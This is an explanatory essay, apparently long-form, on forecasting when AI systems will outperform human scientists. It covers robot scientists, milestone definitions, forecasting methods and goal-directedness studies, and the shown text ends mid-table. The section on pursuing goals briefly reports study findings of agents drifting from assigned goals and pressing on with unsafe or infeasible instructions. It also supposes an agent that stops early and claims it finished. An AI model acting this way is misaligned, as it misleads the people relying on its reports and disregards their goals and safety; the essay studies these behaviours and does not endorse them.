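# When Machines Will Outperform Humans at Scientific Reasoning: Goals, Priorities, Experimental Design and the Forecasts

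## Scientific research as a series of tasks, and the machines built to do them

Since the 1960s, people have tried to hand parts of scientific research to computers. For most of that time, each program did one narrow job, such as working out the structure of a molecule from laboratory data. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much more of the process, in some cases everything from the first idea to a written paper. Researchers and forecasters disagree widely about whether and when such systems will do research better than people. Part of the disagreement is about what "doing research" covers, since a machine can be better than every chemist at one part of the job and useless at the next.

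It therefore helps to split research into six tasks: choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing a test, running the test, interpreting the result, and deciding what to do next. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) instead divides it into literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. That scheme suits systems whose product is a paper, but it has two stages for writing up and no separate stage for interpreting the results.

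### One gene hunt, task by task

A small problem in yeast biology illustrates all six. Yeast cells make enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, and one or more genes carry the instructions for each enzyme. Biologists knew that yeast makes an enzyme called 2-aminoadipate transaminase, a possible target for antifungal drugs, but they did not know which gene encodes it. A robot named Adam, built by Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales, searched for the gene. King describes the search in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*.

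People did most of the work of choosing the question. King's group decided that Adam would match yeast genes to enzymes, and they gave it a logical model of yeast metabolism. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the software then drew up its own list of the enzymes in the model that had no gene assigned to them.

To form hypotheses, the program looked for the same enzyme in other species and found it in the brown rat, where biologists had already identified the gene. It then searched yeast for proteins with a similar sequence, because similar sequences suggest a common ancestor and often a shared function. The search returned three yeast genes, giving three hypotheses. Logicians call this step abduction, the inference from known facts to a further fact that may be true.

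Adam could not observe a gene directly, so it used a freezer collection of yeast strains, each missing one gene. If a missing gene encodes the enzyme, adding a chemical involved in the enzyme's reaction should change that strain's growth differently from that of normal yeast. The design therefore called for growing both kinds of yeast with and without the chemical, many times over. The test compares the two by taking how much the chemical changes the altered strain's growth and subtracting how much it changes the normal strain's growth.

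Robot arms and liquid-handling machines ran the test. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting about four days. It measured only how much light passed through the cultures, which become cloudier as the yeast grows. Interpreting the results was harder. Scientists had already found the genes whose removal changes yeast growth in an obvious way, so Adam needed statistical software to test whether very slight differences were real. The data supported all three hypotheses. Three genes encode the same enzyme, and the enzyme also catalyses related reactions, which probably explains why nobody had found the answer earlier.

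The last task is deciding what to do next. Results went back into the model of metabolism, and the next round of hypotheses and tests started from there. Software weighed the cost of each test against the hypotheses it might eliminate. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because the results determine the next experiment without a person choosing it.

### Programs that did one task

None of Adam's predecessors ran a whole cycle of this kind. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass. DENDRAL used rules taken from chemists to search for a molecular structure that would account for the fragments. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. King credits DENDRAL with expert-level performance in its specialised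 domain, so machines have been matching specialists at isolated scientific tasks for about half a century.

BACON, by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, looked for laws in tables of numbers by combining measured quantities into ratios and products until one stayed constant. Suppose three planets lie at distances of 1, 4 and 9 units from their star and take 1, 8 and 27 units of time to go round it. Distance and period rise together, so BACON divides distance by period and gets 1, 0.5 and 0.33. This ratio falls as distance rises, so BACON multiplies the ratio by distance and gets 1, 2 and 3. The new quantity rises as the first ratio falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets 1 for every planet. This constant is the cube of the distance divided by the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law. The procedure mattered because it turned an apparently creative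 step into a search simple enough to do on paper. But programs of this type relied on people to enter the data or on simulated experiments, as Sparkes and colleagues note. In the planetary example, someone had also already chosen distance and period as the variables.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood flow to the fingers and toes is poor, by combining findings from two sets of papers. One set reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. The other, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, explains that if one literature links A to B and another links B to C, then A may be linked to C. Swanson made this first discovery by analysing titles by hand, according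 to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Software called Arrowsmith later helped researchers make the same kind of search. The method produces only hypotheses, which other people had to test, and *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface* reports that laboratory and clinical studies later confirmed Swanson's predictions.

### Adam and Eve

Adam, a machine that began operating at the end of 2005, combined these tasks. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) report that it formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that were new. They argue that these were the first new scientific knowledge generated by a machine. They counted a hypothesis as confirmed if there was less than a 5 per cent probability of seeing such data were it false. At that threshold,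 20 false hypotheses would yield about one confirmation by chance. Twelve is far more than that, though one or two of them could still be wrong.

Adam's conclusions have less independent support. Manual experiments supported three of them, those about the three genes in the example above, but two years after publication King knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce the results. Adam's tests also indicated that a certain gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, a conclusion that now looks mistaken. Sparkes and colleagues explain that the gene also helps to regulate metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern, and that Adam's model did not represent that kind of regulation. More replicates would not have helped, because the software could not consider this other explanation.

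Some critics said that "laboratory assistant" would be a fairer name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues concede that the machines do not work independently, but reply that assistants do not generally form hypotheses or choose the experiments to test them. Adam did part of the first of the six tasks and all of the other five, but only within a narrow area of yeast genetics, and with a technician on hand because the equipment often broke down.

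Its successor Eve, which began operating in 2009, screens chemical compounds for possible drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes three modes. In the first, Eve tests compounds from a library one after another against a biological target. In the second, it retests the promising ones at several doses to exclude false positives. In the third, it fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, uses the model to pick the next batch to test, and refits the model to the results. People engineered the biological tests and defined the prediction problem.

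Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. The finding came from Eve's first two modes, ordinary screening and retesting, followed by enzyme measurements, and not from the third mode, in which Eve chooses which compounds to test. Williams and colleagues did try the third mode in the laboratory, with three rounds of 96 chosen compounds, but their large comparison with ordinary screening used simulations based on stored results from a library of 14,400 compounds. In one simulation, for the same malaria enzyme, testing between a third and a half of the library was the cheapest option under the costs they assumed.

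Each of Adam's experiments tested a stated hypothesis about a gene. Eve searches for the compound that works best, and can find it without explaining why it works. King traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve, and what he calls AI scientists to Adam.

### Language models, agents and King's four classes

Most of the newer systems are built on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that earlier scientific software rarely worked outside the problem it was designed for. A single language model, however, can summarise a paper, write analysis code and suggest an experiment. An agent is a language model set up to take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment.

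Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Jedlička reports that leading models often scored below 10 per cent in early 2025, and that newer ones had passed 40 per cent by June 2026. Benchmarks lose their usefulness when models improve at this pace, and exam questions test only a small part of the six tasks.

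King sorts scientific AI into four overlapping classes.

| Class | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Helps with one or more research activities under close human direction | A tool that searches papers or writes analysis code |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out research of many steps on a computer, with no need to act on the physical world | The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI |
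| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have set | Eve |
| AI scientist | Combines background knowledge, hypotheses, experiments and interpretation, and revises its hypotheses after the results, with a stated degree of autonomy | Adam |

Sakana's program is called The AI Scientist, but King classifies it as an agentic system and remarks that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist. The line is blurry, since his definition of an AI scientist allows experiments that take place entirely on a computer. King also led the Adam project, so he has a stake in where the line falls. Jedlička draws the boundaries differently, treating assistants and agents as points on a continuum and putting specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in a separate class. AlphaFold's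 database covers more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could determine by hand. It is superhuman at this part of science, but it is not a scientist in King's sense, because people set its problem and chose its training data.

King thinks progress is ahead of schedule on the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build machines that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. He also writes that no existing system matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy.

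### What a forecast of a date contains

A prediction that machines will outperform scientists "in 2040" leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A probability forecast includes this by giving a chance for each date, for example 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2100, with the other 20 per cent covering later dates and never. The year at which the chance reaches 50 per cent is the forecaster's median. Someone with a median of 2040 may still consider 2030 a realistic possibility and may plan for it.

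Surveys then usually report the median of a group, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. One extreme answer barely changes the median, but the median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. If five forecasters give 2029, 2030, 2045, 2090 and 2120 as their 50 per cent years, the median is 2045. It would also be 2045 if they nearly agreed and answered 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046 and 2047. The median also doesn't show what probability either group assigns to the next five years.

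A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. For example, the question "When will a machine discover new scientific knowledge on its own?" was resolved with Adam, according to King's group. But Adam falls far short if the criteria require that no person choose the field or stand by to fix the equipment. Two forecasters who agree about every fact could therefore give dates decades apart because they are using different criteria.

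Some surveys compare the forecasts of subject experts with those of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Most questions in that tournament resolved within about a year, so the superforecasters' record is good evidence of skill at forecasting months ahead but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a technology that may be decades away.

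## What would count as machines outperforming human scientists

If a company says its AI system does chemistry better than chemists, nobody can check the claim until the company says which chemists it means. The system might beat the average researcher but lose to the best one, or beat any single person but lose to a team. It might also beat every chemist who works alone but lose to a chemist who uses the same system. This last comparison matters more as scientists take up these tools.

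The announcement leaves four other things open. The first is how much the system did on its own, since people may have chosen the problem, repaired the equipment and thrown away the bad answers. The second is the range of fields the claim covers, because a system can be excellent at designing catalysts and useless in the rest of chemistry. The third is a limit on cost and time. Without one, a system that uses a million dollars of computing could count as beating a student who would have finished in a week. The fourth is who judges the results, which should preferably be someone outside the company.

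### The main definitions

The most ambitious milestone comes from Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs the research company Sony AI. His *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (2016) challenged researchers to build a system that makes "major scientific discoveries in biomedical sciences" and is "worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond". His *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) dropped the restriction to biomedicine and added a requirement for autonomy and a deadline. The machines should "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050". The prize symbolizes the level of the work, but Kitano wants a continuous flow of discoveries from a system that chooses its own topics and can explain why they matter. His standard for comparing the machine with humans varies. In one passage it should "outperform the best human scientist", and in another it would be "(almost)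 comparable" to top scientists.

The group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition doesn't mention science because "every task" includes it.

Of the many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually detailed one. It requires a commercially available system to outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", by the standards of 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote describes the milestone as beating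 "the top human performance", which is a stricter requirement.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities" needed to speed up science and technology.

OpenAI has two narrower milestones. The first, described in its *Research acceleration* (2026), is an automated research intern that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI says it has already built one. Its next goal, the automated AI researcher, is defined more loosely as a system that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Journalists have described this researcher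 in different ways. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, while Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes one that handles entire research projects. A system could do the second without the first if people gave it each project. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company aimed to build such a researcher "and define what that means". *Research acceleration*, published almost a year later, still gives no test for whether a system qualifies.

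The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the most exact conditions, though only for AI research. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an automated coder takes over all the coding at a leading AI company, and a superhuman AI researcher can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". A system qualifies as an automated coder if it could replace every human coder at the company as it was when the group wrote the definition, using 5 per cent of the company's computing power, and be as productive as those coders were without AI. The superhuman researcher must also have research taste, meaning skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth the time and money. Its taste must equal that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher.

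In the table, "open" means that the wording does not settle the matter.

| Milestone | Human comparator | Autonomy | Fields | Cost and time | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Turing Challenge | The best scientists, matched or beaten | High, including choice of topic | Biomedicine in 2016, wider since | Deadline of 2050, cost open | Nobel committee, as a symbol |
| HLMI | "Human workers", level open | Unaided | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than people, speed open | Open |
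| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Open | All mainly non-physical occupations | At most 5 times the human cost, speed open | More than half of its panel |
| PASTA | Open | Essentially complete | Science and technology | Open, including the size of the speed-up | Open |
| OpenAI's research intern | Skilled researcher, used to measure task length | Low, people direct it | Research at OpenAI | Tasks of up to a few human days, cost open | OpenAI |
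| OpenAI's AI researcher | Open | Some human supervision | Deep learning and alignment | Open | Open, in practice OpenAI |
| Automated coder | A company's coders, working without AI | Complete, for coding | Coding for AI research | 5% of the company's computing power | Open |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A staff made up of copies of the best researcher | Complete | AI research | 1% of computing power, plus 5% for coding | Open |

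### Where the definitions disagree

HLMI covers every task, so it should include most of the rest. The other rows are not in order of difficulty. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without being able to run a laboratory, because physical tasks don't count. It could also be bad at choosing research questions, provided that choosing them makes up less than a tenth of a scientist's non-physical tasks. Such a system would fail Kitano's challenge. A machine that produced a stream of great discoveries in biology would meet Kitano's challenge, but it would fail the AGI definition if it couldn't do an accountant's job.

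Whether a system counts as outperforming scientists can also depend on its cost. A system that does a chemist's work better than the chemist, but at four times the price, is within the Forecasting Research Institute's limit but too expensive to count as HLMI. For Kitano, the price does not matter.

Small differences in a question's wording can have large effects on the answers. The AI Futures Project recounts a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap has more to do with how people respond to questions than with any difference between the events.

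Forecasters can also change what a term means without renaming it. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) required a superhuman AI researcher to work 30 times faster than the best human researcher and to run in 30 times as many copies. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, it kept the name but dropped both requirements. The group's forecasts from before and after the revision therefore give dates for different events.

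The definition of an automated coder shows why it is awkward to compare AI with a person who uses AI. An AI passes the test in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Suppose the engineers alone produce 100 units of work a month, the AI alone produces 110, and the two together produce 300. The AI passes because the company would lose more output by giving up the AI than by laying off the engineers. Yet laying off the engineers would still cut output by almost two thirds. Machines outperforming humans and humans no longer adding anything are separate milestones, though headlines tend to treat them as one.

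A Nobel test also depends on the judges. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel chemistry committee, says a winning discovery must be useful, have a rich impact and open a door to further understanding. Experts can argue for years about whether a discovery meets those criteria. Only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible, so a machine cannot win. Kitano would instead count the challenge as practically met once the committee is on alert for confusion about who, or what, made a discovery. This is a poor test for forecasting, because the committee could become alarmed long before any machine deserved the prize.

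### Four hard cases

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person can, and half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the people behind it. The editorial *Editor's view* treats it as a case in which AI, "rather than human scientists, began to uncover truths about the natural world". King disagrees, because people set the program's problem. The disagreement is about whether a discovery belongs to whatever produces the answer or to whoever sets up the search for it, not about what AlphaFold did. King's reading is more useful for forecasting. If AlphaFold counted as outperforming human scientists, the forecast event would already have happened, even though people still do most of the six tasks of research.

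**The four-colour theorem.** In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of those arrangements could occur in such a map. No mathematician could realistically have done the checking by hand. Hardly anyone describes this as a machine outperforming mathematicians, because people devised the argument and told the computer exactly what to check. It would count, though, under a definition that only required the machine to do an essential step that people can't.

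**AlphaEvolve**, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is harder to dismiss. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One task was to find a way to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The school method takes 64 multiplications for 4x4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2x2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4x4 matrix is a 2x2 arrangement of 2x2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks, and again within each block multiplication, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works when the entries are complex numbers, which include the ordinary numbers.

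The saving of one multiplication grows with matrix size because the procedure also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers. Applied at five nested levels, it multiplies two 1,024x1,024 matrices with 48⁵ multiplications (about 255 million) instead of 49⁵ (about 282 million), roughly a tenth fewer.

People chose this problem and wrote the evaluator, just as they did much of the thinking for the four-colour theorem. But AlphaEvolve outperformed the best people at the search itself, finding a procedure that specialists had not found in more than fifty years, without being told what it would look like. By OpenAI's standards it resembles an intern, because it did a well-defined task under human direction. Output quality and autonomy are separate scales, and a system can be far above human level on one and near the bottom of the other.

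A single great discovery does not by itself show that a machine outperforms human scientists, because the machine may have been lucky. Scientific American describes the Nobel Turing Challenge as requiring "a discovery on a par with top-level human research". A machine that tested a million hypotheses more or less at random and hit on something worthy of a Nobel Prize would meet that description. Kitano, who proposed the challenge, says that one discovery is not sufficient. Suppose a hundred laboratories each run one such machine, and each machine has a 1 per cent chance of a great find. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, yet the winning machine would be no better than the other 99. To tell skill from luck, a judge needs to know how many machines ran, how many trials they made, and whether the winner can do it again.

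Luck alone shouldn't disqualify a machine, since it doesn't disqualify people. Kitano recounts how an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Shirakawa noticed the film, worked out how to make it reliably, and later shared a Nobel Prize for plastics that conduct electricity. He gets credit for the discovery because he saw that the accident mattered. Similarly, if a machine produces a million results and one happens to be important, credit depends on who picked it out. If a person did, a good deal of the science was still human.

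### Better at the parts, or better at the whole

King thinks machines can already do the individual components of science and that the unsolved problem is integrating them. He lists several at which machines are superhuman, such as searching huge amounts of information and analysing enormous datasets. He thinks people are still better at tacit experimental understanding and at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

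Even if machines caught up on those as well and beat people at every component, they could still do worse on whole projects. Suppose a project has six steps, all of which must succeed. A machine gets each step right 80 per cent of the time and never detects its mistakes, so it completes 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, of its projects correctly. A scientist at first gets each step right only 75 per cent of the time, but she notices half of her failures and repeats those steps once. That raises her success rate per step to about 84 per cent, so she completes 36 per cent of her projects correctly.

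If noticing mistakes counts as a component, then the machine was not better at every component. But the list must then also include checking earlier steps, knowing when to go back, and passing the right information from one step to the next, and a test of all these is a test of the whole process. Benchmarks of separate skills usually leave these abilities out. The record scores may also belong to different machines, since one program can lead at predicting structures and another at searching papers without any system that combines them.

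In a study of 57 AI agents by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, which Scientific American reported in October 2025, agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70 per cent of the time but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time when they had to produce an idea, plan and run an experiment, and analyse the data for a full report. If steps fail independently, six steps at 70 per cent each would give a success rate of about 12 per cent, and a rate of 1 per cent would take about 13 steps. Either a whole project contains many more steps than a simple list suggests, or the steps are harder when an agent has to link them. Better agents have appeared since, so the study's figures are out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any system that makes uncorrected mistakes.

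Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI that makes the coding in AI research about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double the overall pace. They admit that they don't know how much such a coder would speed up progress, but their best guess is about five times, because faster coding would also let researchers organise their work differently.

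A machine can also outperform people at science overall while being much worse at one part of it. Suppose a scientist tests 20 hypotheses a year and makes two discoveries, a success rate of one in ten. A machine with a success rate of only one in a thousand would make ten discoveries a year if it tested 10,000 hypotheses. Kitano wants AI scientists to work like this, generating and testing as many hypotheses as possible without first guessing which will be important. He points to chess, where brute force succeeded even though early AI researchers were sure it would fail.

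He also concedes that science differs from chess. The set of possible hypotheses has no clear limit, scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and experiments take money and time. The price of experiments can reverse the result of the example. At $1,000 an experiment, the scientist spends $10,000 per discovery and the machine spends $1 million. At a cent an experiment, the machine spends $10 per discovery, far less than a scientist's time would cost. Brute force is therefore much more promising in mathematics and computing, where a test may take a fraction of a second, than in a field where each test needs a mouse or a particle accelerator.

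### Is PASTA too vague to forecast?

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that some of the best-known milestones cannot be forecast because they lack usable resolution criteria by the standard Tetlock would apply. He mainly criticizes PASTA and "transformative AI", Karnofsky's broader term for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

People often try to make "transformative AI" more precise by requiring an effect on the world as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Vinding points out that the world economy grew almost threefold between about 1760 and 1840, and roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so by that measure ordinary computers have plausibly been transformative already. Another definition requires software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster. Vinding grants that this is more precise but thinks it misses much of what worries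 people, because AI could take over most important decisions while the economy grew by 1 per cent a year.

The definition of PASTA does not specify how much automation must "speed up" science. Full automation might make science a hundred times faster or only slightly faster. Vinding expects automation to come gradually. He argues that a scientist from an earlier century might say machines already do the vast majority of scientific work, since computers now do nearly all the calculating and drawing. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation could take years and feel much like the steps before it.

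Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" is quite vague and that he couldn't simply hand it to superforecasters, but he thought it pointed at something important for which he had no better term. On PASTA, he answered that some degree of automation would make science move dramatically faster than ever before. He argued that the number of human researchers limits progress today, and that AI that did their work could help produce more and better AI researchers, creating a feedback loop. He said he had reasons for believing this but had not proved it.

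Vinding reasonably asked in reply why, if the term is not fit for superforecasters, it is fit for a forecast of a single date or for Karnofsky's own estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance within 15 years.

Someone defending a vague forecast can answer that it may be useful even if nobody can score it. If every sensible reading of PASTA put its arrival within the same five years, while the forecaster was unsure by several decades, the vagueness would add little to the uncertainty. This defense holds if the change is abrupt, as Karnofsky expects, because a sudden acceleration would satisfy the loose and strict readings at almost the same time. But if Vinding is right that automation will be gradual, the readings could be satisfied decades apart. The dispute over wording therefore depends partly on how fast automation will go, which no definition can settle.

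Vinding's argument is still stronger on track records, because a forecaster can never clearly be wrong about an event whose conditions nobody has agreed on. Making PASTA testable would require a specified rate, such as ten years of progress in one year, and a unit of scientific progress, and no proposed unit has satisfied everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids a similar problem by asking whether more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. Anyone can check the answer, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinions as well as AI progress.

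## How well AI systems pursue research goals and find their own

AI systems are fairly good at pursuing a goal that someone has given them, and they have recently become good at working out an unstated goal in simple games. There is little evidence that any of them sets research goals of its own. A doctoral student is expected to develop all three abilities. She usually begins with a problem her supervisor has chosen. Later the supervisor may only give her some odd measurements, and she has to work out what needs explaining. By the end she should be choosing her own problems.

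### Pursuing a given goal

An AI system may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it has the skill and doesn't use it, and a pass rate doesn't show which. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The paper measures this by comparing a model's performance on a whole task with the performance its skills, tested one at a time, would allow.

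Their tests take place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10 per cent, so the sensible course is to measure several times and average. Separately, the researchers ask the same model only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate thousands of towers with errors of that size, to see how tall the towers would be if the model measured as carefully during the whole task as it does when measuring is its only job. The score is

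goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its skills allow − random result)

Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build 17 cm towers but builds 16.6 cm ones, it achieves 1.6 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. A second model measures badly and could build only 16.5 cm towers, but it does build them, so it scores 1. Its score is higher even though its towers are shorter, because it makes full use of its measuring skill.

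Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower from the measurements it had. GPT-4 was almost perfect at building an arrangement the researchers specified, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked roughly the same across four different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

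Longer tasks also give a model more text to keep track of, which could explain the lower performance. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the task one step at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length is not the full explanation. Training may also contribute, since developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could lead a model to skip the fifth measurement. The study also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often invented the simulation's replies. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the method still applies.

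The formula needs a list of the skills involved, but the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does not. It is based on how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that the behaviour serves a goal. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes to the side with cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what the mouse does. She averages −0.69 if she predicts 50-50, and −0.50 if she assumes that the mouse is after the cheese but imperfect, and so predicts 80-20. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

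But the measure gives the same score, 0.19, to a mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that has a perfect sense of smell but wanders off one time in five. It therefore mixes ability with goal-directedness, which is the problem the block towers address. It also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the cheese predicts that mouse's behaviour as well as it predicts the behaviour of a mouse that always runs towards it.

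Later tests have found more specific weaknesses. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a small OpenAI model move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Keys usually matter in games, so the model may have been following a familiar pattern rather than the goal it was given. A researcher makes a similar mistake by running a customary control experiment that the question doesn't need.

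Persistence is another weakness. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked commercial coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software repositories. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but at 100 items they succeeded in only three of nine attempts under each condition. Nine attempts is a small sample, but an agent that stops partway through a list of 100 papers and reports that it has read them all would be a liability in a literature review.

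Agents can also drift from one goal to another. *Technical Report* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, especially over long tasks and under pressure from competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents, told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, mostly kept to the goal under pressure. But they often drifted too when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. A laboratory where agents continue each other's work would have to watch for this.

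More goal-directedness is not always better, because a good scientist gives up on an experiment that can't work. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer. In about 81 per cent of cases on average, they showed an intention to carry out an instruction regardless of whether it was feasible, safe or sensible.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an AI system can do towards a given goal is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

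METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

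chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the same curve gives a chance of 0.8.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for later models, using METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

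| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

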